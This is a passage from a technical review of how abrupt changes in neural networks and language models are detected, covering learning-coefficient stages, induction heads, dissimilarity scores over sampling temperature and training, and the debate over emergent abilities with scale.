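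They placed a boundary wherever the LLC curve levelled off, because a plateau suggests that the network has settled for a while near one solution. This gave five stages for each model. They then looked for changes in structure or behaviour.

| Stage | Training steps | Change they found |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predicts each token from the one before it |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Starts to use positions; learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
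| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form; the model makes better use of earlier text |
| LM5 | From 17,000 | None |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | Learns the best prediction that ignores the context |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | Infers the rule from the context |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; many weights in the final normalisation layer go to zero |
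| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | The same changes continue and spread to earlier layers |
| LR5 | From 320,000 | None |

The stages cover all of training, so every change falls inside one of them, and a better test is whether the changes line up with the boundaries. The boundary at step 900 lines up well. The model's predictions were closest to simple two-token statistics at about that point, and information about position began to help only afterwards. The boundary at step 8,500 is less clear, since attention to the previous token rose on both sides of it. The descriptions of stages LR3 and LR4 are much the same. Hoogland and colleagues say that the stages and the changes "roughly coincided", but they did not compare the match with that of randomly placed boundaries.

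The stages recurred across random seeds. All five training runs of the language model went through the first four stages, though the fifth stage split further in three of them. All five runs of the regression model went through the same five stages. The LLC also revealed stage boundaries that other measures missed. In the regression model, the total curvature and the largest curvature of the loss showed only one of the four boundaries.

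The LLC fell during LM3, LR3 and LR4, whereas Chen and colleagues saw it rise at every transition. Hoogland and colleagues have no full explanation, but they suspect that it fell in the regression model partly because some weights went to zero, which stopped many other weights from affecting the output. The regression model's performance on typical sequences kept improving during these stages, so both the loss and the LLC fell. By the free-energy formula, the later solution would then be better for any amount of data, ignoring the constants, so there would be no Bayesian antecedent.

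### Induction heads

One of the best-known sudden changes in language models, the formation of induction heads, happens during LM3 and LM4. Suppose the name "Dursley" has appeared once in a text, split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". When "D" and "urs" appear again, the model should predict "ley", even if the name never appeared in training. Two attention heads can do this together. A previous-token head in the first layer adds information to each token about the token before it, so the first "ley" is marked as following "urs". At the second "urs", an induction head in the next layer attends to the "ley" with that mark and copies it as the prediction.

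In 2022, Olsson and colleagues described how these heads form suddenly. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) summarises their results for 34 transformers. Every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Before the change, earlier text improved the models' predictions by less than 0.15 nats (units of loss based on natural logarithms), and afterwards by about 0.4. An improvement of 0.4 nats means that a model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability. One-layer models, which cannot combine two heads in this way, did not show the change.

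The usual measure of in-context learning is the loss on a late token, such as the 500th, minus the loss on an early one, such as the 50th. This score measures behaviour, so it cannot explain why the behaviour changes. The attention of particular heads is closer to an order parameter, because it is near zero before the induction circuit forms and large afterwards, and it measures part of the mechanism.

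In Hoogland and colleagues' model, the heads that would later form the circuit began to write to and read from the same directions during LM2, before their attention patterns or the model's output changed measurably. Researchers had to know which heads to examine to find this early sign, but they could see from the LLC curve that something was changing without knowing where to look.

### Models with billions of weights

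The LLC has since been estimated for much larger models. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) cites applications to Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and to a reward model, which scores other models' answers, with 9 billion. The paper notes that nobody had independently identified a mechanism in these models to compare with the estimates.

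They made such a comparison in Pythia-1B, using all 154 released checkpoints. The task was to choose the closing bracket that matches the last open one. They removed and restored parts of the model, and identified 26 of its 144 components (attention heads and MLPs, the layers between them) as a circuit for this task. They then measured how much the loss constrained each component and how much removing it changed the model's predictions.

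The total curvature for a component tended to change when its effect did. The typical correlation between these changes was 0.51, after allowing for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step. Replacing the component's own effect with that of the median component still gave 0.50, so most of this correlation reflected a trend across the whole model. The number of constrained directions, which is closer to the LLC, was more specific to the component, with a correlation of 0.40 for its own effect and 0.13 for the median one. But for the components in the circuit, the correlation with this count was only 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that these components grew stronger along directions that the loss already constrained, which raises the curvature but not the count.

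The model learned this task gradually, and at the end of training it chose the right bracket only 59.5 per cent of the time. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether the measures find the right components, but it provides little evidence about abrupt changes.

Other researchers have used the same sampler to study susceptibilities. *Structural Inference* (2025) estimates how a quantity related to the LLC of one component would respond to a slight change in the data. It calculates this response from the fluctuations of the undisturbed system, as physicists do for a magnet, so the model doesn't have to be retrained. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) computes a separate susceptibility for each component and each token in its context, and looks for clusters among these values. Researchers use susceptibilities mainly to connect parts of a model with kinds of text, not to detect transitions.

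### Does the sampler measure the LLC?

All of these estimates depend on the sampler's settings. If its steps are too large, the estimate can diverge, and if they are too small, the estimate does not settle before sampling ends. If the pull towards the trained weights is too weak, the sampler may move to a better solution. Hoogland and colleagues chose their settings by trying a grid of values, and report that changing the batch size made very little difference. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses a version that adapts the step size to each weight. These precautions help make the estimates stable, but a stable estimate may still differ from the true LLC.

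Ji and colleagues raise a more serious doubt. The LLC describes weights extremely close to the trained ones, but under standard settings the sampler moved each weight by several times the typical size of a weight and changed the model's predictions. When the sampler was pulled toward the trained weights strongly enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected only the pull.

They therefore limited the changes to a region where the predictions stayed almost the same. There, the estimate was almost entirely a count of directions with enough quadratic curvature. The next correction, from directions where the loss rises as a fourth power, was only about 0.03 per cent of the estimate at one typical setting. The count also had no definite value. Raising the inverse temperature 100-fold made it about 16 times as large, because the curvatures range continuously from large to tiny, with no natural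 cutoff.

The standard estimate may still be useful. It correlated (0.46) with the model's growing ability to represent the distance to the last unclosed bracket, while none of the strictly local measures did. It seems to respond to something that happens during learning, although an estimate from such large movements has no defined meaning in the theory.

Another problem is that the LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in training is usually not at one. The sampler might therefore move toward lower loss instead of staying near the network's current parameters. Hoogland and colleagues still got stable estimates when they pulled the sampler strongly enough toward those parameters, but they describe the reason this works as an open problem.

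Gradient descent also does not sample from a posterior, and the amount of data does not change in the way the free-energy formula assumes. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighbourhood of each checkpoint as a small Bayesian model. This is a reasonable answer to both problems if the goal is to describe a checkpoint, because the description does not depend on how training reached it. But the approach cannot predict when the next transition will happen, because that prediction relied on comparing distant solutions.

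### Boundaries on a smoothed curve

Hoogland and colleagues smooth the LLC curve before looking for plateaus because the raw estimates are noisy. At a peak or a trough the slope is zero, so the stage boundary is fairly clear. If the curve only flattens and then continues in the same direction, they have to choose how small the slope must be to count as a plateau. They acknowledge that the result also depends on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, and whether they measure the slope against training time or its logarithm.

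They reply that once these choices are fixed, a program finds the stages without further judgement. The agreement between seeds supports this, although all the seeds used the same choices. Fixing the settings on one model and applying them unchanged to another would be more convincing. Listing the changes of interest before looking at the curve would also help.

Even a reliable boundary would give little warning, because a plateau is recognisable only after the curve has left it, and the smoothing uses later checkpoints to estimate the slope at earlier ones. The method is better suited to dividing a finished run into stages than to monitoring a run in progress.

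### Closer to an entropy

Unlike magnetisation, the LLC, $\lambda$, measures the rate at which an entropy falls as $\log n$ grows. In the free energy $nL + \lambda\log n$, the first term corresponds to energy. The second is the negative logarithm of the volume of nearly optimal weights, and the logarithm of a volume of states is an entropy. In *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, Plummer (2026) likewise classifies the learning coefficient as a slope of the free energy and lists order parameters separately.

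Entropy can still reveal a transition. It jumps when water boils, for example. But two different phases can have the same entropy, so its value does not identify the phase. The LLC has the same limitation in the toy model, where the 6-gon and the variant of the 5-gon with a positive bias both have an LLC of 8.5. The two differ in their number of corners, but only someone who already knows about the polygons would think to count corners.

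Plummer tries a more general order parameter for a network with ten hidden units. Multiply the sizes of each unit's incoming and outgoing weights to get its strength $s_i$, and compute

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i s_i\right)^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}.$$

This order parameter is the effective number of active units. It is 10 if all ten units are equally strong and 1 if only one is active. As the inverse temperature rises, the number falls, and it fluctuates most where the posterior is divided between different numbers of units. It does not fully meet Plummer's own requirement that an order parameter depend only on the function the network computes, because splitting a single active unit into two identical halves raises the number from 1 to 2 without changing the function.

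Hoogland and colleagues use the LLC to find where in training to look for a change, and then search for a more specific measure of that change. They have not found one for stages LM5 and LR5. They do not claim that the LLC itself identifies what a network has learned.

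## Abrupt changes in the text a language model produces

The measures described so far require researchers to choose which weights, activity or test results to examine. Researchers can instead look only at a network's output and test whether it changes unusually fast as some setting varies. Physicists developed such methods for materials whose order parameter they did not know, and in 2024 Arnold and colleagues adapted one to language models.

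### Learning by confusion

*Learning phase transitions by confusion* (van Nieuwenburg, Liu and Huber, 2016) introduced the method. Suppose a physicist has samples of a material at temperatures spread evenly from 0 to 4 and suspects a transition in that range. The physicist picks a trial boundary, labels every sample below it "cold" and every sample above it "hot", and trains a neural network to predict the labels. Repeating this with other boundaries gives a curve of the network's accuracy against the boundary temperature.

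| Trial boundary | Accuracy if the material changes only at 2 | Accuracy if it never changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

With the boundary at 1, samples of the same phase carry both labels, so the network can do no better for that phase than predict the more common label. The curve is therefore shaped like a W if there is a transition and like a V if there is none.

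Van Nieuwenburg and colleagues found a V-shaped curve for random data and a W-shaped curve for the Ising magnet. The middle peak of the W was at the exact critical temperature on a 20 × 20 lattice, but slightly off on a 10 × 10 lattice. They stopped training once a clear W had formed, which is a risky rule when nobody knows whether there is a transition. *Exploring neural network training strategies to determine phase transitions* (2020) also warns that the method can detect changes in the data that are unrelated to a physical phase transition.

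The method in *Attention to Order* (Özönder, 2025) needs no trial boundary. Özönder trained a new transformer at each of 29 temperatures to fill in hidden spins of an Ising magnet, which is easier when the spins are correlated. The loss jumped between temperatures of 2.2 and 2.3, an interval that contains the exact critical temperature of 2.269. The attention patterns changed at slightly too low a temperature, between 2.1 and 2.2.

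### The dissimilarity score

No classifier is needed if the probability of every output is known. Arnold, Lörch and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning phase transitions*, relate the accuracy of the best possible classifier to the total variation distance,

$$\text{TV} = \frac12\sum_x \left|P_{\text{left}}(x)-P_{\text{right}}(x)\right|,$$

where $P_{\text{left}}$ and $P_{\text{right}}$ are the distributions of outputs on the two sides of the boundary. That classifier makes errors at a rate of $(1-\text{TV})/2$.

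A language model supplies the probabilities itself. It assigns a probability to each token it might produce next, and multiplying these along a text gives the probability of the whole text. In the 2024 work, Arnold and colleagues take the $L$ nearest settings on each side of a trial boundary and average the model's distributions over each side. For each generated text, they then calculate the probability that it came from the correct side, double it and subtract 1. The average over texts is their linear dissimilarity score, which can also be written as

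$$D = \frac12\sum_x \frac{\left[P_{\text{left}}(x)-P_{\text{right}}(x)\right]^2}{P_{\text{left}}(x)+P_{\text{right}}(x)}.$$

It is 0 if the two sides produce the same texts equally often and 1 if they have no texts in common.

Suppose a model answers "True" with probability 0.9 on the left and 0.1 on the right, and otherwise answers "False". The total variation distance is (0.8 + 0.8)/2 = 0.8. For the linear score, a "True" has a 0.9 probability of coming from the left, so each "True" that does come from the left contributes 0.8. A "False" has a 0.1 probability of coming from the left, so each one that does contributes −0.8. The average for the left side is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the right side gives the same.

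When $L = 1$ and the two settings are a small distance $\delta T$ apart, the score becomes

$$D \approx \frac14\,\mathcal F(T)\,\delta T^2, \qquad \mathcal F(T) = \sum_x P(x|T)\left(\frac{\partial \ln P(x|T)}{\partial T}\right)^2.$$

$\mathcal F$ is the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a distribution is to a parameter. In a magnet at equilibrium, the Fisher information with respect to temperature is proportional to the heat capacity, the energy it absorbs per degree of warming. The dissimilarity score is therefore more like a susceptibility than an order parameter. It is high at a boundary and low in both regimes, so a low score does not show which regime a model is in.

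The link to Fisher information also explains why classifiers have misplaced some transitions. Some magnetic films have a transition so gentle that the heat capacity stays finite at the critical point and peaks at a different temperature. Classifiers trained on such systems have placed the transition at that peak.

### The width of the window

The choice of $L$ determines which changes stand out. The table gives the highest score for three ways the probability of "True" might vary along a row of settings.

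| Probability of "True" | $L = 1$ | $L = 6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 and stays there | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Is 0.9 at a single setting and 0.1 everywhere else | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 in eleven equal steps | 0.01 | 0.19 |

Distinguishing a lasting change from a single odd setting requires a wide window, but a wide window also produces a peak in the middle of a steady climb, so comparing several values of $L$ is safer than relying on one. A fixed threshold on the score cannot identify transitions, because the score at $L = 1$ shrinks with the square of the spacing between settings.

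### Integers in the prompt

Arnold and colleagues tried the score on models with 70 million to 8 billion weights, which were small even by 2024 standards, and generated only ten tokens per answer.

The first control parameter that Arnold and colleagues varied was an integer $T$ in the prompt "T is larger than 42. True or False?" The score had a clear peak at 42 for two models trained to follow instructions, Mistral-7B-Instruct and a chat version of Llama 3 8B. It was flat for the base models, which had learned only to continue text. The researchers conclude that the instruction-tuned models seem able to order integers and the base models do not.

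The peak alone is weaker evidence than that, because a model that gave the wrong answer every time would have the same peak. A flat curve is also ambiguous, because a base model might continue the prompt with another quiz question regardless of its ability with integers. One has to read the answers to tell these cases apart.

They then used the integer alone as the prompt. All the Pythia models had a peak between 2020 and 2021, probably because of the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. In that range, Pythia's tokenizer uses one token for numbers below 2021 and two for numbers from 2021 onwards. Llama and Mistral split numbers differently and had no such peak. Both Mistral models and the Llama base model had a smaller peak around 2023 and 2024, perhaps because their training data ended around then.

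### Frozen, coherent and disordered text

The second control parameter was the sampling temperature $T$. A language model gives each possible next token $i$ a number $z_i$, and the token's probability is proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$. At $T = 1$, the model uses the probabilities it learned. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens, and very high temperatures make all tokens nearly equally likely.

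For one prompt, the score for Pythia 70M had peaks near temperatures of 0.02 and 0.5. These peaks separate three regimes, which Arnold and colleagues call frozen, coherent and disordered. In the frozen regime the model gives practically the same continuation every time, and in the disordered regime it produces nonsense. The peak temperatures varied a lot between prompts, although many prompts had a peak near a temperature of 1, a peak far below that, or both.

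A near-tie between two tokens could produce the low peak. If their learned probabilities are 0.30 and 0.29, the first token is 1.4 times as likely as the second at $T = 0.1$, 5 times as likely at 0.02, and almost 900 times as likely at 0.005. The temperature at which the text freezes would then depend on how close the two probabilities are, which varies with the prompt.

As a check, Arnold and colleagues calculated a heat capacity, the rate at which the average energy of the texts changes with temperature. They defined a text's energy as the negative logarithm of its probability at $T = 1$. The heat capacity's peaks and dips were close to those of the score. At some low temperatures, however, the heat capacity was negative, meaning that the average energy fell as the temperature rose, which is impossible for a magnet in equilibrium with its surroundings.

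A language model's average energy can rise as the temperature falls because the model chooses one token at a time. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. Ten equally likely tokens can follow A, but only one can follow B. Each text that starts with A then has a probability of 0.06 and an energy of 2.81, while the text that starts with B has a probability of 0.4 and an energy of 0.92. At $T = 1$ the average energy is 2.05. Near $T = 0$ the model always starts with A, because the choice of the first token doesn't account for what follows, and the average energy rises to 2.81.

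### Transition or crossover

Arnold and colleagues write that the peak near 0.5 is "perhaps better described as a crossover". They saw a similar peak in a simple model that picks each word according to its overall frequency alone. The words in that model do not interact, so they cannot undergo the kind of collective change that happens in a magnet.

A large vocabulary is enough to make such a change steep. If one favoured word has a probability of 0.9 at $T = 1$ and 50,000 others share the rest equally, the favoured word's probability falls to 0.51 at $T = 1.2$ and 0.11 at $T = 1.5$. Each of the other words is still very unlikely at $T = 1.5$, but there are so many that their combined probability is 0.89.

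For generated text, the natural measure of system size is the length of the text, which can be increased without changing the model. Tokens play the role of spins. To show a transition, the peak in Fisher information per token would have to grow with length, as the peak in heat capacity per spin does in a magnet. A higher peak in the total would not be enough, because the Fisher information of independent tokens adds up and so grows in proportion to length. Arnold and colleagues did not test whether the peak per token grows.

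### Later tests on temperature

Nakaishi and colleagues (2024), in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, studied correlations between distant words, mainly in text from Pythia 160M. They added up the correlations between proper nouns. The sum diverged at low temperatures, where the text repeats itself, and stayed finite at high ones. They found the same behaviour in four larger Pythia models, with up to 2.8 billion weights.

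*States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them* (2025) places a transition at a temperature of about 0.8 and describes three states: periodic, critical and amorphous. Correlations decayed as a power of the distance for up to 2,000 words at temperatures between 0.7 and 1, and exponentially in the amorphous state.

*Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025) studies larger models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights. It reports that their output changes from meaningful text to nonsense through a continuous transition like the Ising magnet's, and that the critical temperature is the same at every model size. However, agreement between model sizes is not a substitute for comparing texts of different lengths.

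Power-law correlations are weaker evidence of a critical point than they may seem. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, replaced the language model with an artificial grammar whose next-token probabilities they could calculate exactly. In this grammar, one symbol at the top of a tree produces two symbols, each of which produces two more, and so on for ten levels, giving 1,024 tokens. They generated texts at many temperatures and measured the mutual information between tokens (how much knowing one token helps predict another).

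The mutual information followed a power law at every temperature tested. Raising the temperature made it smaller and made it fall faster with distance, but these changes were gradual across the whole range. The power law can be explained using a simplified version with two symbols, in which each step along the tree multiplies the correlation by some factor $q$ below 1. Doubling the distance between two tokens adds only about two steps to the path between them, so it multiplies the correlation by about $q^2$ however far apart they already are, which gives a power law. If $q$ is 0.8, each doubling leaves about 64 per cent of the correlation. It leaves about 41 per cent of the mutual information, which is proportional to the square of the correlation when the correlation is small.

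At high temperatures, the mutual information soon became indistinguishable from sampling noise, sometimes leaving only three levels of the tree to fit. Real language is also richer than a fixed tree, and Kühn and Rosenow do not rule out a transition in language models. Nakaishi and colleagues found a diverging sum, which is separate evidence for such a transition, but a power law alone could come from the structure of sentences and paragraphs.

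Abrupt changes can also happen within a single answer. *Blink of an eye* (2025) studies critical windows, short stretches of generation in which the model settles on one kind of answer. The relationship between temperature and the number and size of these windows differed across three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion weights.

### Peaks during training

In the third experiment, Arnold and colleagues compared Pythia checkpoints taken every 1,000 training steps (the paper calls them epochs). They used 20 prompts from web pages and seven very short ones, such as "I" and "?". The largest change came at the start of training.

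With $L = 1$, the short prompts also gave clear peaks near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. These came from outlier checkpoints, at which the model's output changed sharply before returning almost to normal at the next checkpoint. The change would have persisted if the model had entered a new regime. Arnold and colleagues confirmed the outliers by directly comparing the checkpoints on either side of each one.

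Arnold and colleagues also applied the score to the weights by sorting each attention layer's weights into 10,000 narrow ranges and comparing the histograms. Different layers changed quickly at around steps 20,000, 40,000, 50,000 and 80,000. Three of these times match the outliers, but they leave open whether the weight changes and the outliers are connected. The change near step 80,000 is the hardest to classify, because the output still has a peak there with $L = 6$.

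### Large scores for small differences

The score treats every difference between texts alike. If a model changed from answering "True" to answering "true", the score would be 1 although the meaning was the same. If fine-tuning raised the probability of a dangerous answer from 0.1 to 2 per cent, and the model otherwise gave one fixed reply, the score would be only 0.009. That twentyfold increase could matter a great deal but would be easy to miss on a plot.

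One remedy is to group the texts by meaning before computing the score, for example into correct, incorrect and evasive answers. This makes a peak easier to interpret, but someone has to choose the groups, and the main attraction of the method was avoiding such choices. A reasonable compromise is to use the raw score to find peaks worth examining and then read samples from both sides of each one. The raw score suits this because nobody has to select a quantity to measure after seeing the results. Researchers still choose the prompts, the spacing of the settings and $L$, and should fix these in advance.

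### Counting words

Hong and Hong chose by hand which quantities to measure. Throughout training, they generated text from their small Shakespeare model with five random seeds and divided the text into 21-word windows. They counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text. Their main order parameter was the index of dispersion, the variance of the number of correct words per window divided by its mean. The index is 1 for a Poisson distribution, which describes rare, independent events, and lower if the counts are more regular.

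Early in training, the dispersion was near 1 for correct words and well below 1 for incorrect ones, but the pattern later reversed. Hong and Hong place the reversal between steps 230 and 250 and interpret it as a change from scattered successes to regular, structured use of words.

The swap would happen even without any new structure. Each window contains exactly 21 words. If each word is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, the number of correct words has a mean of $21p$ and a variance of $21p(1-p)$. The dispersion is therefore $1-p$ for correct words and $p$ for incorrect ones. As $p$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the dispersion of correct words falls from 0.9 to 0.1, while that of incorrect words rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Hong and Hong also measured how far the whole distribution was from a Poisson distribution and treated this as independent evidence, but for correct words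 this distance also increases with $p$.

Hong and Hong's other measures do not follow from this formula. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the number of different incorrect words peaked near step 250, then collapsed. These changes show that the model went from fragments to short words fairly quickly. However, the timing is looser than Hong and Hong claim. They describe step 300 as "approaching transition" and step 350 as within the transition band, although both come after step 250.

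They also report that the dispersion of the correct words briefly returned towards 1 during the transition. This could be a sign of real clustering if the share of correct words did not fall at the same time. Plotting the measured dispersion against $1-p$ at each checkpoint would show whether the clustering was real, because any gap between the two would have to come from words that depend on one another.

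## Sudden gains in capability with scale

Developers can predict a language model's loss quite well as they enlarge the model and train it on more text. Scores on individual benchmarks are harder to predict, and some stay at the level of guessing over a large range of model sizes before rising steeply. A benchmark score would be a convenient order parameter because every developer already measures it. It fails one of the five tests, since a score cannot explain its own jump, but it could still mark a boundary if the jump is real.

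### The claim of 2022

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of these jumps. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' curve. They also call the change a phase transition, meaning a dramatic change in behaviour. They measure scale mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes.

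| Test | Model family | Smallest model above guessing (weights) | Its training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| MMLU | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
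| Word in Context, a test of word meaning | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

On MMLU, the models listed for the three families differ fourfold in number of weights but less than twofold in compute, so compute looks like the better control parameter. The three results cover different selections of MMLU's subjects, however, and each threshold could lie anywhere between the model listed and the next smaller one in its family.

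Wei and colleagues warn that these thresholds are not fixed properties of the abilities. A PaLM model with 62 billion weights did better than chance on 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain this. A model's failure at one size can also be a poor guide to how larger models will do. When GPT-3 failed at Word in Context, its developers suspected its design or training objective, but a larger model of the same general type later succeeded.

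### How marking can create a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long, and the model earns a point only if all ten are right. If it gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it earns the point with probability $p^{10}$.

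| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.006 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Going from 0.6 to 0.8 halves the number of mistakes but adds only 0.1 to the score. On a test with only 100 questions, a model at 0.6 has a 55 per cent chance of getting none right, so it would probably appear to have no ability.

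To bring in scale, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of weights $N$. For an answer of $L$ tokens, this gives

$$\text{exact match} = p^L = \exp\left[-L\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{-a}\right],$$

where $a$ and $c$ are positive constants. The formula is smooth at every $N$, yet its curve looks much like the published jumps. Errors on different tokens are not really independent, as they acknowledge, so the formula is only approximate.

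"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the scoring method explains sudden gains, using four models from the GPT-3 family with 350 million to 175 billion weights. On two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, the exact-match score jumped with model size when answers had four or five digits. When the same answers were scored by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved gradually. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. The scoring method therefore explains much of the apparent jump. But the largest model has 26 times as many weights as the next largest, and four models are too few to tell whether anything abrupt happens between these sizes.

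For most other models, Schaeffer and colleagues had only published scores to work with. In BIG-Bench, two scores accounted for more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities: exact match, and a multiple-choice score that gives a point only if the correct option has the highest probability. To interpret that figure, one also needs to know how many BIG-Bench results use these two scores in the first place. Luck is another possible source of jumps. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 scores per task and about 10 model families, some combinations should jump by chance. (Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of combinations at about a million, but their figures multiply to 88,000.)

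Researchers have also produced sudden gains deliberately by changing how they score a model. In one family of small networks, accuracy at recognising handwritten digits improved steadily with network size. A stricter score, which gave a point only for classifying several digits correctly in a row, made the same improvement look like an emergent ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues claim that some published examples of emergent abilities come from the analysis, but they don't rule out that language models can have such abilities. Their method of finding examples can also miss some. It divides the total gain in score by the typical step between neighbouring model sizes, measured as the square root of the median squared step. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent. The steps are 5, 10 and 70, so the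 result is 85/10 = 8.5, which is below the cut-off, although most people would call the last step a jump.

### Thresholds in smoother measures

A gradual measure is useful here only if it tracks the ability being measured. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, object that counting wrong digits does not track the ability to add. The answers 22 and 11 to the sum 10 + 11 each have one wrong digit, but 22 is much closer to 21. A model could also get the first digit of many sums right by adding the first digits of the two numbers, without having learned to carry. Its count of wrong digits would then fall smoothly before it could add.

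Multiple-choice tests pose a different problem for the marking explanation, because they have no long answer in which small errors multiply. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for thresholds there with smoother measures. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested each at many points during training. On eight of twelve sets of questions, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems. On these, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the training loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed.

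For the two exams, Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability that the model gives to the correct option, and the threshold remained. They also tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others), so lower is better. This score improved while the loss was still above 2.2, but the improvement didn't show any knowledge. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 has a Brier score of 0.75, while one that gives 0.7 to an option picked at random and 0.1 to each of the others averages 1.02. A model can therefore go from 1.02 to 0.75 just by becoming less confident.

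This weakens one of Schaeffer and colleagues' results. They showed that LaMDA's jumps on several multiple-choice tasks became smooth improvements when measured with the Brier score, but part of that improvement could have come from better calibration.

If we subtract the score for guessing, the four curves resemble an order parameter at a continuous transition, staying at zero while the loss is above 2.2 and growing gradually as it falls below. The curves for the three model sizes also coincide, which makes loss a better control parameter than size. But because they coincide, the bend does not get sharper between 1.5 and 32 billion weights, so there is no sign of a transition that becomes singular as networks grow. The value 2.2 also does not apply to other models in general, since a different tokenizer or collection of text changes the loss.

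A flat score can also hide changes that cancel. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted the questions in each test by difficulty. As models grew, scores on hard questions first fell and then rose, while scores on easy questions rose, fell and rose again. With made-up numbers, the effect looks like this:

| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
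|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 30% | 25% | 27.5% |
| Second | 40% | 15% | 27.5% |
| Third | 30% | 25% | 27.5% |
| Largest | 60% | 30% | 45% |

Judging by the average score, the first three models seem equally capable and the fourth suddenly better. Wu and Lo found that the overall score starts to rise sharply when performance on the easy questions resumes its normal improvement with scale, and they use the separate curves to predict where this will happen. If the prediction works, the jump is no longer emergent in the original sense, because it can be predicted from smaller models.

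Another objection is that the tests may not measure separate abilities. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Lu and colleagues, who attribute the supposed emergent abilities to in-context learning combined with memory and knowledge of language. On this view, a model that suddenly passes many tests may have learned one general skill, using the examples in its prompt. The question would then be whether in-context learning itself appears abruptly, which it does during training, when induction heads form.

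The dispute has not ended. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

### One training run per size

Most scaling curves have one model at each size, because training a large model several times costs too much. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers with hundreds of random seeds at each size. One task was adding numbers of up to 35 digits in training and 40 in the test. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the share of successful networks grew fairly gradually, but the most common score jumped when successes began to outnumber failures.

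A single run per size can easily make such a gradual change look like a step. Suppose the chance of success at five sizes is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If five researchers each train one model of a different size and plot the results together, there is a 57 per cent chance of a single clean step from failure to success. Repeating the exercise could put the step at a different size. There is also a 41 per cent chance that a larger model fails where a smaller one succeeded.

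Zhao and colleagues still found the two groups when they replaced exact match with the largest loss on any token in the answer, which changes continuously, so all-or-nothing marking does not create them. In this respect the jump is real, because a given network either has the skill or lacks it. But the size at which a particular series of models jumps depends partly on chance.

To test language models without training them from scratch many times, they took Qwen2.5 models, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and continued training on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. With 5 per cent MMLU questions, most of the models with half a billion weights scored near zero because they didn't answer in the right format. At 10 per cent, the scores split into two groups, one near zero and one at or above the 25 per cent expected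 from guessing. Above 20 per cent, all 80 models scored at or above the guessing level. Models with 1.5 billion weights already reached the guessing level consistently at 10 per cent.

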